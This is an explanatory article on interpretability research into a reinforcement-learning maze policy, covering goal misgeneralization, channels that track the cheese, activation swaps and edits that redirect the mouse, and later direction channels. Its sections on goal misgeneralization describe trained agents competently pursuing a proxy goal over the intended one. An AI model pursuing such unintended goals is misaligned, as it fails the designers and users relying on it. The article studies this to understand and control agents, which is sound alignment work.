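# Finding and Redirecting Goals Inside Trained Reinforcement-Learning Policies

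## What a trained policy is, and what it would mean to find a goal in it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule rates what happens, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make actions that led to good scores more likely. Many programs trained this way behave as if they had goals, although nobody has written a goal into them. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one such program, a neural network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes containing a piece of cheese. About halfway through its calculation, the network computes 32,768 numbers. When the researchers overwrote just one of them, the mouse often ignored the cheese and headed for the part of the maze that corresponded to that number. They did this without retraining the network or changing its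 input, a picture of the maze. Their control was partial, since some places were much harder to steer the mouse to than others.

Whether the researchers changed the mouse's goal depends on what a trained network contains and on which of several meanings of "goal" we use.

### From reward to policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation from its environment at each step and takes an action. The environment then changes, and a reward function assigns a number to the result. One run from start to end is called an episode. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a neural network, usually written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a on seeing s. The network's weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, determine those probabilities.

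The maze network learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. PPO alternates between two phases. First it runs the current policy for a batch of steps and estimates an advantage A for each action, meaning how much better the following rewards turned out than one would have expected from that situation. Then it adjusts the weights. The basic method that PPO refines moves them in the direction given by the batch average of

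A × ∇ log π(a | s)

where the second factor is the change to the weights that would make action a more likely on seeing s. A positive advantage pushes the probability up and a negative one pushes it down. PPO adds a brake. It tracks the ratio between an action's new and old probability, and it removes any gain from pushing that ratio outside a narrow band, for example 0.8 to 1.2, during one round of updates.

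Reward enters this procedure only through A. After training, the weights are fixed and the reward function is no longer used. The finished policy takes in a picture and outputs probabilities, and the picture contains no reward or running score. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual formulation, in which the agent's goal is to choose a policy that maximizes expected reward. That fairly describes the criterion by which training selects weights, but not a quantity that the trained network uses to pick a move. The policy contains no line of code such as "go to the cheese", so anything that has the same effect must be somewhere in the weights.

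Murphy's overview also covers goal-conditioned policies, written π(a | s, g), which take a goal g as a second input. To redirect one, you supply a different g. The maze network has no such input, so anyone who wants to redirect it from within must first find where something like g appears in its calculation.

An agent's estimate of future reward may not show what goal it pursues. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), who trained the maze networks for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a design with two outputs: an "actor", which gives the action probabilities, and a "critic", which estimates future reward and helps to compute the advantages during training. They compared the two in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps to a coin that, in training, always lay against a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they made that wall permeable, the critic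 gave its highest estimates just in front of it, but the agent carried on through it in all 114 cases in which it got that far. The actor and the critic had learned different things from the same rewards, so the critic's estimates would have wrongly predicted what the agent did.

### Inside the network

A forward pass is a single run of the network from picture to probabilities. The maze network receives a 64×64 colour image and passes it through 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights across a grid and, at each position, computes a weighted sum of the numbers under the window. The output is a new grid, called a channel. Each layer has many channels with different weights, so they can respond to different features of the image. The numbers in these grids are called activations.

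The 15 layers form three blocks of five, in a design called IMPALA. Each block starts with a convolution and a pooling step that halves the grid's width and height. Two residual blocks follow. Each contains two convolutions and adds their result to its own input, so information from earlier layers can pass forward along with what the later ones compute. After the third five-layer block, the network flattens the output into a single list and converts it into action probabilities.

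Mini and colleagues made their edit after the first residual block of the second IMPALA block, where there are 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 activations in total. The positions in a channel still correspond roughly to places in the image, because convolutions pass information only between neighbours. A pixel in the corner of the image can influence at most 25 of a channel's 256 positions at this depth. The game grid measures 25×25 squares, so each position covers about one and a half squares in each direction.

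The network has 3.5 million parameters, nearly all of them weights, and after training they are the same in every maze and at every step. Activations are computed afresh in each forward pass. The network also has no memory. It takes only the current image as input and carries nothing over from the previous step. If the mouse heads steadily for one place over thirty steps, the steadiness has to come from the weights and from what stays constant in the image. Because nothing carries over, an activation edit lasts only as long as someone reapplies it at each step.

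### The maze and its cheese

The maze game comes from Procgen, a suite of 16 games with program-generated levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built it to measure how well trained agents handle levels they haven't seen (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). In the maze game, the mouse starts at the bottom left of a maze that ranges from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, with walls filling the rest of the grid around smaller mazes. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one direct path joins any two squares. The mouse can move in four directions or stay put. The network has fifteen outputs because all Procgen games share the same format, and several outputs produce the same move. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on a few hundred levels do much worse on new ones, and that closing the gap can take as many as 10,000 training levels.

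Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks, each on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, so the networks are unlikely to be relying on memorized mazes. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. The networks differed in where the cheese could be during training. For network n, it was placed on a random open square within the n×n squares at the top right. This means the cheese was always in the corner itself for network 1, but could be anywhere open in a large part of the grid for network 15. Mini and colleagues analyzed the internals of network 5.

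### Competent pursuit of the wrong thing

A network trained with cheese only in the top-right corner walks past the cheese when it is placed elsewhere and goes to that corner. Widening the training region helps, but Langosco and colleagues found that the agents kept using location as a stand-in for cheese until the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues tested network 5 in 5,239 mazes where the cheese lay outside the training corner and the paths to the cheese and the top right diverged at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71 percent of these mazes. In many of the others it went to the top-right corner, and in some it settled in neither place.

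Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. In a new situation, the agent keeps its skills but earns little reward because it acts as though it were optimizing something other than what the designers intended. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or wanders about. To make the distinction exact, they ask whether the agent's path is better explained by a system pursuing some goal or by a "device", an arbitrary table of responses to what is immediately in front of it. They define goal misgeneralization as low reward on a path that the goal hypothesis explains better. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading reliably to the goal's former location came from a goal-directed agent, against 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorized route. The researchers constructed these paths by hand, so the exercise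 validates the definition but provides little evidence about trained networks, for which the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

This happens because a step towards the cheese in training was nearly always also a step towards the top right. Both dispositions therefore received the same advantages in the update rule, and nothing in the reward separated them. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training a policy to approximately maximize average reward allows goal misgeneralization, whereas training it to approximately minimize worst-case regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) does not. In grid-world experiments, the regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the policy that the theory calls for.

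Predicting which stand-in a network will pick up is harder. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, following color over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents on objects of varying shape and color, some of them on two different objects in succession, and found that shape usually mattered more. The agents' choices between objects they had never seen together were consistent enough that, in 89.73 percent of held-out pairs, a single score per object predicted which one an agent would reach more often. Agents trained in two stages often kept their preferences from the first. The two results on color may differ because of the particular objects used, which is a reason not to guess a network's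 goals from a description of its task.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans using a model of how the world responds to its actions. Improving that model should reduce failures caused by lack of capability, but if the policy ranks outcomes by a biased standard, it will also get better at planning towards the wrong outcomes.

### Target location, plan and standing goal

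All of these findings concern behavior. An agent that "acts as though" it were optimizing for the corner may contain a representation of the corner, a general tendency to move up and right, or something nobody has a name for. Anyone looking for a goal inside the agent has to decide what would count as one, and in everyday speech "goal" can mean at least three things.

Suppose a woman walks to a bakery every Saturday because she likes fresh bread. The bakery on Mill Road is her target location. Her plan is the route she has in mind, which crosses a bridge. Her liking for fresh bread is a standing goal, which she would still have in a city where she knew no bakeries. If roadworks close the bridge, she changes her plan and keeps her target. If a neighbour tells her that the bakery has moved to the station, her target changes, but she still wants bread. If she gives up bread and starts buying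 newspapers from the shop next to the bakery, her standing goal has changed, but her walk looks much the same.

Someone who sees her turn towards the station knows that her target has changed, but not whether a neighbour has misinformed her or she has stopped caring about bread. Observers of the maze edit are in the same position. The edit changes one number in a channel whose activations are normally high where the cheese is, so it may work like the neighbour's false report. Mini and colleagues describe such channels as goal representations, but in the terms used here they track a target location. Showing that an edit has replaced one standing goal with another would take different tests, in which the agent has to find the new target for itself.

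Skill at mazes also doesn't show that a policy has a plan. A mouse that takes the right turn at every fork might be following an internally represented sequence of moves, but a network that computes only the next move at each step would produce the same path.

Psychologists have long faced a similar difficulty with animals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes goals as representations that combine flexibly with knowledge of the world to guide behavior, which distinguishes them from habits. In the classic experiment, researchers move the water in a maze that a rat has learned. If the rat soon stops running to the old place, that is evidence of a goal, but if it keeps going there, it may be acting from habit. Network 1 gives a mixed result on a rough version of this test. When the cheese is moved in plain view, its mouse still goes to the corner, much as a rat with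 a habit would. But it also reaches the corner in mazes it has never seen, which it could not do by repeating a memorized series of turns.

The three notions also call for different evidence inside a network. A representation of the target location should be a pattern of activations that changes when the target moves but not when only the walls change. Evidence of a plan would be activations that encode moves several steps ahead. A standing goal has to persist across mazes, so in a network without memory it is in the weights, in how later layers turn a signal about the cheese's location into a tendency to go there.

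## How the signals that track the cheese were found in the maze network

Before searching inside the network, Mini and colleagues wanted to know under what conditions the mouse it controls heads for the cheese rather than the top-right corner. In many mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the informative mazes are those with a decision square, where the paths to the two places split. The branch the mouse takes from this square is evidence of where it is going.

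### When the mouse goes for the cheese

The researchers picked 10,000 mazes at random, ran the mouse through each once, and kept the 5,239 described earlier, which have a decision square and cheese outside the training corner. They then looked for maze features that predict whether the mouse will reach the cheese.

They tried eleven. Ten were distances between the cheese, the decision square and the top right of the maze. They measured each distance in two ways, as a straight line across the grid and as a number of steps along the maze's paths. The eleventh was how far the cheese lay from the bottom-left corner of the grid. To turn these features into predictions they used logistic regression, which fits an equation of the form

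log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the predicted probability that the mouse reaches the cheese, the x's are features of the maze, and the b's are coefficients fitted to the data. A negative b for a distance means that the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese as that distance grows. The researchers fitted the equation to 80 percent of the mazes, tested its predictions on the remaining 20 percent, and repeated this with different random splits.

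Someone who always predicts that the mouse will reach the cheese is right in 71.4 percent of these mazes. Six features beat that figure on their own, with accuracies between 73.2 and 77.5 percent, and all six measure how far the cheese is from something. The distance between the decision square and the corner was no help by itself. A combination of three distances reached 82.4 percent:

- the straight line from the cheese to the top-right square
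- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight line from the decision square to the cheese

All three had negative coefficients. Together they make over a third fewer errors than the constant guess, but they are still wrong in more than one in six mazes.

For example, in one maze the mouse went four squares out of its way to get cheese on the right-hand side. In another, it left behind cheese two squares from its starting point in the bottom left and headed for the top right.

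The effect of step distance is expected, because reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, which makes cheese ten steps away worth more than cheese thirty steps away. But the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese also improved the predictions when the equation already included step distance, even though a straight line through walls doesn't affect how soon the reward arrives. Mini and colleagues take this to mean that visual closeness to the cheese triggers pursuit, although the network sees the whole maze at once. A convolutional network could plausibly learn this, since it can compute nearness in a picture far more easily than the length of a winding path.

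### What the correlated distances leave open

The two distances from the decision square to the cheese are strongly correlated (0.886), so regression has trouble estimating how much each one contributes. The variance inflation factor measures how much a feature's overlap with the others increases the variance of its estimated coefficient. For two features with this correlation, it is 1 / (1 − 0.886²), or about 4.7, and statisticians often treat anything above 4 as a warning. With all six predictive features in one equation, two of the factors exceeded 100.

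Overlap of this kind can reverse a coefficient's sign. On its own, having more steps between the cheese and the top-right square went with fewer visits to the cheese. In the equation with all six features, the same distance had a large positive coefficient, as though it made visits more likely. The researchers therefore put little weight on the size of any coefficient and checked which signs stayed the same. Over 2,000 random splits of the data, only the coefficients for the three distances listed above never changed sign (one published table omits the last one's minus sign, apparently by mistake). These three also kept their signs when the researchers ran the regression on 200 random subsets of the six features. Using only these three distances lowered accuracy by 1.7 points compared with using all six features.

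Removing one distance at a time shows roughly how much each contributes. Without the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, accuracy falls from 82.4 to 75.9 percent. It falls only to 81.9 percent without the step distance, and to 81.7 percent without the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. These last two distances overlap, so either can largely substitute for the other. Each test set held about 1,050 mazes, so the evidence for a separate effect of visual closeness is a difference of about seven mazes per set. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, removing the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese did not reduce accuracy.

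They also looked at 13 of the 15 networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, leaving out networks 1 and 2, which never pursued cheese outside the top right. Using about 550 mazes per network, they found negative coefficients for the step distance and the straight-line distance from cheese to corner in all 13 networks. The coefficient for the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one.

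The researchers have better evidence than regression that step distance matters. They lengthened the path from the decision square to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, and the mouse became far less likely to turn towards the cheese. The regression predicts whether the mouse arrives, and a mouse that picks its moves at random from the network's probabilities has more chances to go astray on a long path, even if it "prefers" the cheese just as much. The edited mazes avoid this problem because the researchers looked directly at the probabilities of the moves. Edits that change only the straight-line distance are harder to construct, and the few they made gave mixed results.

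Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on context. The statistics firmly support the weaker claim that whether the mouse pursues the cheese depends on the layout of the maze. But an agent with one fixed set of preferences could also behave this way. If it valued the cheese and the corner at constant amounts and discounted each by the number of steps needed to get there, it would take nearby cheese and pass up remote cheese, and a regression would predict its choices quite well. Straight-line distances through walls would not affect such an agent's choices, so the evidence against this explanation is that two such distances help predict what the mouse does. The evidence for the distance from the decision square to the cheese is unreliable, for the reasons just given. The distance from the cheese to the corner is the best predictor of the three, and its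 influence makes sense as a result of training, in which the cheese the mouse learned to approach was always near the corner. It could still be a proxy for a feature that nobody measured.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

If the mouse's behavior depends on how far away the cheese is, the network must be extracting the cheese's position from the image somewhere. Mini and colleagues looked for this information in the 128-channel layer described earlier, about halfway through the network. Ulisse Mini had written a maze editor that let them move the cheese without changing the walls and see how the activations changed.

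Peli Grietzer found the first of these channels, channel 55, by starting with those that differed between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Channel 55 has a patch of positive activations at the cheese's position, typically around 0.6, and slightly negative activations, around −0.2, over most of the rest of the grid. When the cheese moves left in the maze, the positive patch moves left too. The researchers inspected all 128 channels by eye and found ten more that follow the cheese: 7, 8, 42, 44, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113.

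Mini and colleagues call the network's representation of the cheese redundant because of these copies. But they also saw signs that the copies are not quite interchangeable, because later layers appear to use channel 42 differently from channel 55.

Selecting channels by eye involved no numerical threshold for following the cheese, so another observer might have picked nine or fourteen. People also notice patterns that look like what they are searching for. This method would miss part of the cheese's position if the network stores it as a combination of values across many channels, none of which resembles a spot of cheese.

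A channel could track the cheese without affecting the mouse's moves. The same convolutional layers also feed the critic, the output that estimates future reward, and the cheese's position is useful for that estimate. Finding out whether a channel affects the moves requires changing its activations.

### Swapping activations between mazes

The researchers intervened by resampling, which replaces some activations with those the network computes on a different input. To resample activations in maze A, where the mouse is about to move, they used maze B, which has different walls but has its cheese at the same place in the picture. They ran the network on B and recorded the 2,816 activations in the eleven channels. Then they ran it on A, overwrote the eleven channels after the chosen layer with the values from B, left the other 117 channels unchanged, and completed the forward pass.

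If the eleven channels carry only the cheese's position, this swap leaves that information unchanged, and the mouse should behave as before. If maze B has its cheese somewhere else, the later layers receive the wrong position, and the mouse's choice should often change. The test thus separates the cheese's position from anything else the channels might carry, such as the arrangement of the walls.

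Mini and colleagues tested the swap in 200 mazes. It changed the network's most probable action at the decision square in 40 percent of them when the cheese in maze B was elsewhere, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. This difference, about 80 mazes against 22, is too large to attribute to chance. The network's choice between the two branches depends on the information these channels carry about the cheese's position.

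The 40 percent should not be expected to reach 100, because in some mazes the mouse was going to the corner anyway, and in others the false position lies down the same branch as the true one. The 117 untouched channels also still come from maze A and may contain some information about where its cheese really is. The 11 percent is a bigger problem for the strict form of the hypothesis, because those swaps changed the mouse's choice without changing the cheese's position. The researchers acknowledge that the channels must have some weak influence that does not come from the cheese's position.

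They also looked at what the mouse did in individual mazes. When the swapped activations came from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, the mouse went to that location. When they came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, it mostly ignored the false location and went to the top right. The mouse often ignores real cheese far from the top-right corner too. These examples are limited evidence that the swap gave the mouse a new target, because the mouse also tends to go to the top right when there is no cheese. A swap that only erased the cheese's true position could produce much the same paths. The 40 percent figure is ambiguous in the same way, because it shows that the mouse's choice changed but not that the mouse went looking for cheese in the new place. Settling the question requires a target away from the mouse's usual route, so the researchers edited channel 55 directly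 to specify one and checked whether the mouse went there.

### The weaker result over whole mazes

These swaps follow the logic of causal scrubbing, a method that Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022 to test explanations of what part of a network does. If a part depends on only a few features of the input, the network should perform as well as before when all the other features are randomized. Mini and colleagues stated their explanation in this form: the eleven channels depend only on the cheese's position in the image, the other 117 may depend on anything in the image, and the later layers compute the action from both.

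They then ran a broader test in 30 mazes. In each maze, they placed the mouse on every open square in turn, computed the action probabilities with and without resampling, and averaged the change over all the squares. They measured the change as the total-variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the probability of going up falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and that of going right rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the distance is 0.3, or 30 percent. As a control, they repeated the test with eleven channels chosen at random from the remaining 117.

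| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 control channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Some of these results fit the explanation. Changing the cheese's position made the disruption about 40 percent larger for the cheese-tracking channels, but not for the control channels, where the small gap between 0.60 and 0.54 is in the opposite direction. So the channels in this layer are not all equally involved with the cheese.

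The 0.88 is harder to reconcile with the researchers' explanation. If the eleven channels depended only on the cheese's position, swapping in activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should have changed almost nothing. Instead, it disrupted the mouse 70 percent as much as swapping in activations from a maze with cheese in a random place. It also disrupted the mouse more than swapping the control channels, which nobody had made any claims about. This is why the researchers called the numbers somewhat weaker than they would expect if their explanation were entirely accurate.

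The researchers' main reply is that they chose channels that respond visibly to the most important object in the maze, and these may have an unusually large effect on the action probabilities. Replacing anything in them would then cause more disruption than replacing something in an average channel. A small check supports this. Resampling channel 55 alone changed the probabilities by 0.18 percent with the cheese in the same place and by 0.31 percent with it elsewhere. For channel 52, which the researchers picked at random, both figures were 0.06 percent.

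The reply explains why 0.88 can exceed 0.60, so the comparison between the table's rows is now only weak evidence against the explanation. But the reply doesn't explain why 0.88 isn't close to zero. Replacing a channel's contents with identical contents changes nothing, however strongly the channel influences the action. Since the cheese is in the same place, the differences in the channels' contents must come from the walls or some other part of the image. The channels therefore carry the cheese's position along with other information, which contradicts only the claim that they carry nothing else.

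The researchers also point out that an average over all squares can't distinguish many trivial changes from a few decisive ones. Most squares in a maze are corridors, where a mouse heading for the cheese and a mouse heading for the corner often make the same move. If a maze has 150 open squares, and a swap shifts 0.6 of the probability from one branch to the other at a single fork and changes nothing else, the mouse goes somewhere else, yet the average change is 0.4 percent, about the size of the gap between 0.88 and 1.26. That is a good reason to give more weight to the test at decision squares, though that test would be stronger evidence if it had included control channels, as the whole-maze test did.

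### What the channels carry

Together, the tests show that halfway through the network's forward pass, channels that a person can recognize hold information about where the cheese is, and that the later layers use this information to compute the next move. Both kinds of test were needed, because watching the channels showed where the information is but only the swapping showed that the network uses it.

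Mini and colleagues chose these channels because they follow the cheese, but the mouse often goes elsewhere, so the channels represent only a possible target. Whether the mouse goes there depends on what the later layers do with the position. Those layers must somehow reproduce the preference found in the regressions for nearby cheese and for cheese close to the corner. Mini and colleagues did not find out how the layers do this, nor did they find a matching set of channels for the top-right corner, the other place the mouse heads for. Such channels may not exist, since a general tendency to move up and right would take the mouse to much the same place.

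### What people expected beforehand

Results like these can seem obvious in hindsight. Before publishing them, Alexander Turner, who supervised the project and writes online as TurnTrout, posted *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. He asked readers to put probabilities on what the team would conclude, and promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive. Shard theory holds that training leaves an agent with many separate influences on its decisions, each active in certain situations. Only a handful of volunteers replied in the comments, so their answers are just a few informed guesses.

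Several respondents anticipated the behavior. One expected the mouse's behavior to depend on straight-line distance to the cheese but not on distance through the maze, which was half right. Another gave a 90 percent chance that the mouse would be more likely to take cheese closer to the top right. Most also thought the cheese would be easy to find inside the network. One question asked whether a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, could recover the cheese's position at the same layer with more than 70 percent accuracy. Those who answered gave probabilities between 60 and 80 percent.

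The respondents disagreed much more about the network's goals. One put 80 percent on the network having a single objective that it planned over, another put 60 percent on it having several goals that depend on context, and a third put 99 percent on something weirder.

TurnTrout also asked whether the influences on what the agent pursues would be "roughly disjoint" from its other capabilities, so that changing where it is trying to go wouldn't affect its general ability to solve mazes. People put the probability at about 12, 25, 30, 60 and 80 percent. The person who said 25 thought it might be hard to disentangle the agent's goals from its model of the maze in a network that processes the maze as a picture. They had already talked to the team, but tried to answer as if they hadn't. The person who said 80 mentioned their own recent work on a related network, so they may have answered after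 the results were out.

The respondent who gave the lowest estimate applied it only to "something more nontrivial than editing where it perceives the cheese". The swaps are encouraging for the easier task of changing where the mouse perceives the cheese, which this respondent did not want to count. Even with activations from a maze whose cheese was somewhere else, the action probabilities changed by only 1.26 percent on average, so the mouse's ability to get around a maze stayed nearly intact.

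## Moving the target by changing a few activations

The swaps between mazes did not show whether the mouse was looking for cheese in a new place or had lost track of the real cheese. Alexander Turner suspected that if he moved the high values in channel 55, the mouse would follow them. To test this, Mini and colleagues set one position in the channel, away from the cheese, to a large value and watched where the mouse went.

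### The edit, step by step

The procedure for steering the mouse to a chosen square is short:

1. Find the position in channel 55 that corresponds to the square. The game grid is 25×25 and the channel is 16×16, so multiply each coordinate by 16/25 and round. A square at (20, 10) gives (12.8, 6.4), which is position (13, 6).
2. Give the network the current picture of the maze and run it up to the layer that contains channel 55.
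3. Replace the activation at the chosen position with +5.5, and leave the other 32,767 activations in the layer as they are.
4. Run the remaining layers, draw a move from the resulting probabilities, and let the mouse make it.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new picture, and repeat until the episode ends.

Each position in the channel covers more than one square of the maze, so the edit targets a small region rather than an exact square.

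Channel 55 normally reaches about 0.6 where the cheese is, so 5.5 is roughly nine times its usual peak. Mini and colleagues chose this strength by trying a range of values by hand on one maze, so it may not be the best choice for others. The value is also off-distribution, meaning that the network does not produce it on ordinary inputs. The mouse often walked around the walls to the target region and ignored the cheese, even though the later layers had no training on such a value and might have produced aimless wandering.

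The edit also leaves the later layers with conflicting information, because channel 55 still has its usual patch of positive values at the real cheese, and the other ten channels mark the real cheese too. Mini and colleagues point out that this could have ruined the network's ability to get through a maze, for example if it used the cheese's position to work out where the top-right corner is. In a variant of the edit, they overwrote the whole channel, with −0.2 everywhere except at the target. This steered the mouse about as well and made it slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because channel 55 no longer marked the real cheese.

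The same kind of edit in channel 88 had a similar effect. In channel 42, it influenced the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top right. So a large number in a cheese-tracking channel doesn't always attract the mouse. The researchers did not report trying the edit in a channel unrelated to cheese, which would have been a useful control.

They also tried editing several channels at once, at the same position in each. One version set all eleven cheese-tracking channels to +1.0. Another set the seven they considered most effective (8, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89 and 113) to +2.3.

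### Scoring the edit

To measure how well the edits work across many mazes, Mini and colleagues defined the normalized path probability:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps on the shortest path from the mouse's starting square to the target, and pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct move at the i-th square along that path. The product of these probabilities is the chance that the mouse follows this path all the way to the target. Taking the t-th root gives their geometric mean, a kind of average probability per step, so that distant squares don't score lower just because their paths are longer. For example, if the mouse makes the correct move with probability 0.8 at every square, the score is 0.8 whether the target is five steps away or fifty.

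The researchers tested every open square in 100 mazes, applying the edit that targets the square and computing this score for the path to it. They plotted the results as heatmaps, coloring each square by how well the edit targeting it worked. On 13×13 mazes, the average score over all open squares was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 alone and 0.695 for the edit to all eleven channels.

These averages are per-step probabilities, not success rates for reaching the target. If the mouse makes the correct move with probability 0.695 at every step and the target is ten steps away, its chance of walking there directly is 0.695¹⁰, or about 2.6 percent. With 0.647 per step, the chance is about 1.3 percent, and even with 0.9 it is only 35 percent.

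But the score excludes cases where the mouse reaches the target less directly, such as after pausing or stepping into a side corridor and coming back out. If the remaining probability of 0.305 at each step all went to staying put, the mouse would always arrive eventually, after about 14 steps on average instead of ten.

The score can also be high when the mouse rarely arrives. Suppose nine of the ten moves have probability 0.95 but the tenth, at a fork, has only 0.05. The geometric mean is then 0.71, which is higher than either published average, although the mouse takes the wrong branch 19 times out of 20. The mouse can therefore be almost certain to fail on one path and almost certain to succeed on another that has a lower score. The published averages also mix squares next to the start with squares dozens of steps away, so no formula can convert them into an average success rate. Counting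 how often the edited mouse arrives would give that rate, but the researchers did not publish such a count.

The scores also need a baseline, because the unedited mouse visits some squares anyway. Its scores are high along the path from its starting point in the bottom left to the top-right corner, and lower away from it. Mini and colleagues show these scores in a heatmap but give no average, so we can't subtract a single baseline from 0.647 or 0.695. They also report the ratio of the edited score to the unedited one for squares at various distances from the top-right path. On average the ratio is above 1 at every distance, so the edit makes even remote squares more likely destinations. Because the score is an average per step, even a ratio of 1.2 would make a direct ten-step walk about six times as likely.

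Editing more channels worked better, even though the change to each one was smaller. The researchers tuned the strength separately for the one-channel and eleven-channel edits, so the advantage of the eleven-channel edit probably doesn't come just from greater strength. This advantage suggests that the later layers use several of the channels when they respond to cheese. In the ten-step example, the increase from 0.647 to 0.695 doubles the chance of a direct walk.

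### Where the edit fails

The edit works best for targets that the mouse would pass, or nearly pass, on its way to the top-right corner. With the seven-channel edit, the average score is about 0.9 for squares on the top-right path. It drops below 0.3 for squares 25 steps from the path and is around 0.2 for the most remote squares. If each move has a 0.3 chance of being correct, the chance of ten correct moves in a row is about six in a million.

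Mini and colleagues also applied the edits from their showcase examples, unchanged, to other mazes of the same size. When the target was far from the top-right path, the mouse tended to go to the top-right region instead. In some mazes its most probable path didn't change at all. A reader of the original write-up asked how often they could send the mouse to the far corners of the largest mazes. One of the researchers guessed about 50 percent for the top left and 14 percent for the bottom right, using around eleven edited activations, but had not measured either rate.

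The policy is harder to steer in larger mazes. When the researchers measured many mazes, average scores fell as the mazes grew. Three randomly generated mazes in the earlier, first write-up had suggested the opposite, since the largest seemed to allow more steering than the others. This is a good reason not to rely too much on the striking individual examples, some of which the researchers had picked because they looked good.

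All of these scores come from mazes without cheese, which the researchers removed to reduce the variance of their measurements. The scores therefore measure how well the edit attracts the mouse when no real cheese competes with it. In the individual examples, the cheese was present and the mouse sometimes passed it by, but the averages do not measure how often the edit draws the mouse away from real cheese.

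Mini and colleagues also compared the edits with putting real cheese on the target square and leaving the network unchanged. The real cheese steered the mouse better than any of the edits. They infer that the network has other ways of pursuing cheese that don't involve the eleven channels. This is likely, since they picked the channels by eye.

The gap does not measure how much they missed, though, because the edits are also a crude imitation of cheese. Real cheese produces a patch of moderately positive values in channel 55, while the edit produces one extreme value. Real cheese also enters at the first layer, so by the layer where the edit is made, cheese in the middle of the picture can affect 100 of the 256 positions in every channel. The edit starts at one position in one to eleven channels and can spread only through the second half of the network.

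The mouse often ignores real cheese far from the top-right corner, so even a perfect imitation of cheese in the bottom right would fail to attract it in many mazes.

### From a place to a direction

After the edited layer, the network still has to turn a position in the maze into a move. Seven convolutional layers remain, and each passes information only between neighboring positions. A pooling step between these layers shrinks the grid to 8×8, so each position covers about 3×3 maze squares. Only the two dense layers at the end, in which every output depends on every input, can directly combine information from opposite sides of the maze.

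Jan Betley (2023), in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, studied the last convolutional layer, just before the dense ones, to find out why the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. He started with two mazes that differed in a single wall, so that the way to the cheese was up in one and to the right in the other. Parts of the network with the same activations in both mazes could not distinguish the two situations, so he looked for parts where the activations differed a lot.

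The largest difference was in channel 121 of that layer. (Channels are numbered separately in each layer, so this number is unrelated to those of the cheese-tracking channels.) Betley rotated the two mazes to get eight pictures and added up the channel's activations in each. None of the activations in this layer are negative, so they can't cancel out. The sums were 36.7 and 35.3 in the two pictures where the way to the cheese led up, and between 1.4 and 10.4 in the other six.

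The high values occur only around the mouse's position. A cheese-tracking channel in the middle of the network is active where the cheese is, but by the last convolution, a signal at the mouse's position corresponds to a direction. The layers in between must have combined information about the target, the walls and the mouse by passing it between neighboring positions.

Betley then checked whether channel 121 indicates the way to the cheese in random 25×25 mazes. He placed the mouse on decision squares and kept only cases where the channel's sum was above 30. He did this for 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 region, as in training, and for 1,000 with the cheese elsewhere. He ran the same test on channel 73, which is high when the way to go is to the right. In every case, either the cheese or the top-right corner lay in the direction the channel indicated.

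| Strong signal in | Cheese placed | Cheese is in that direction | Mouse goes in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 121 (up) | as in training | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Channel 121 (up) | elsewhere | 39.1% | 95.1% |
| Channel 73 (right) | as in training | 98% | 98% |
| Channel 73 (right) | elsewhere | 33% | 98% |

A strong signal in either channel almost always matched the way to the cheese when the cheese was where it had been in training. When the cheese was elsewhere, a strong signal matched the way to the corner in about two thirds of the mazes, and the mouse nearly always went that way regardless. The later layers respond to a strong signal the same way in both situations, even though it doesn't reliably indicate the way to the cheese in the second.

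Betley notes that the difference between the two conditions is probably somewhat exaggerated because he did not control for distance. When the cheese is in its training region, decision squares tend to be closer to both the cheese and the corner.

The mouse followed channel 121 more often in some of the mazes with cheese elsewhere than in others. It went up in 99 percent of cases when the corner was up, but in only 89 percent when the cheese was up. In the remaining 11 percent, something other than channel 121 must have turned the mouse away, most likely other channels that favored the branch to the corner.

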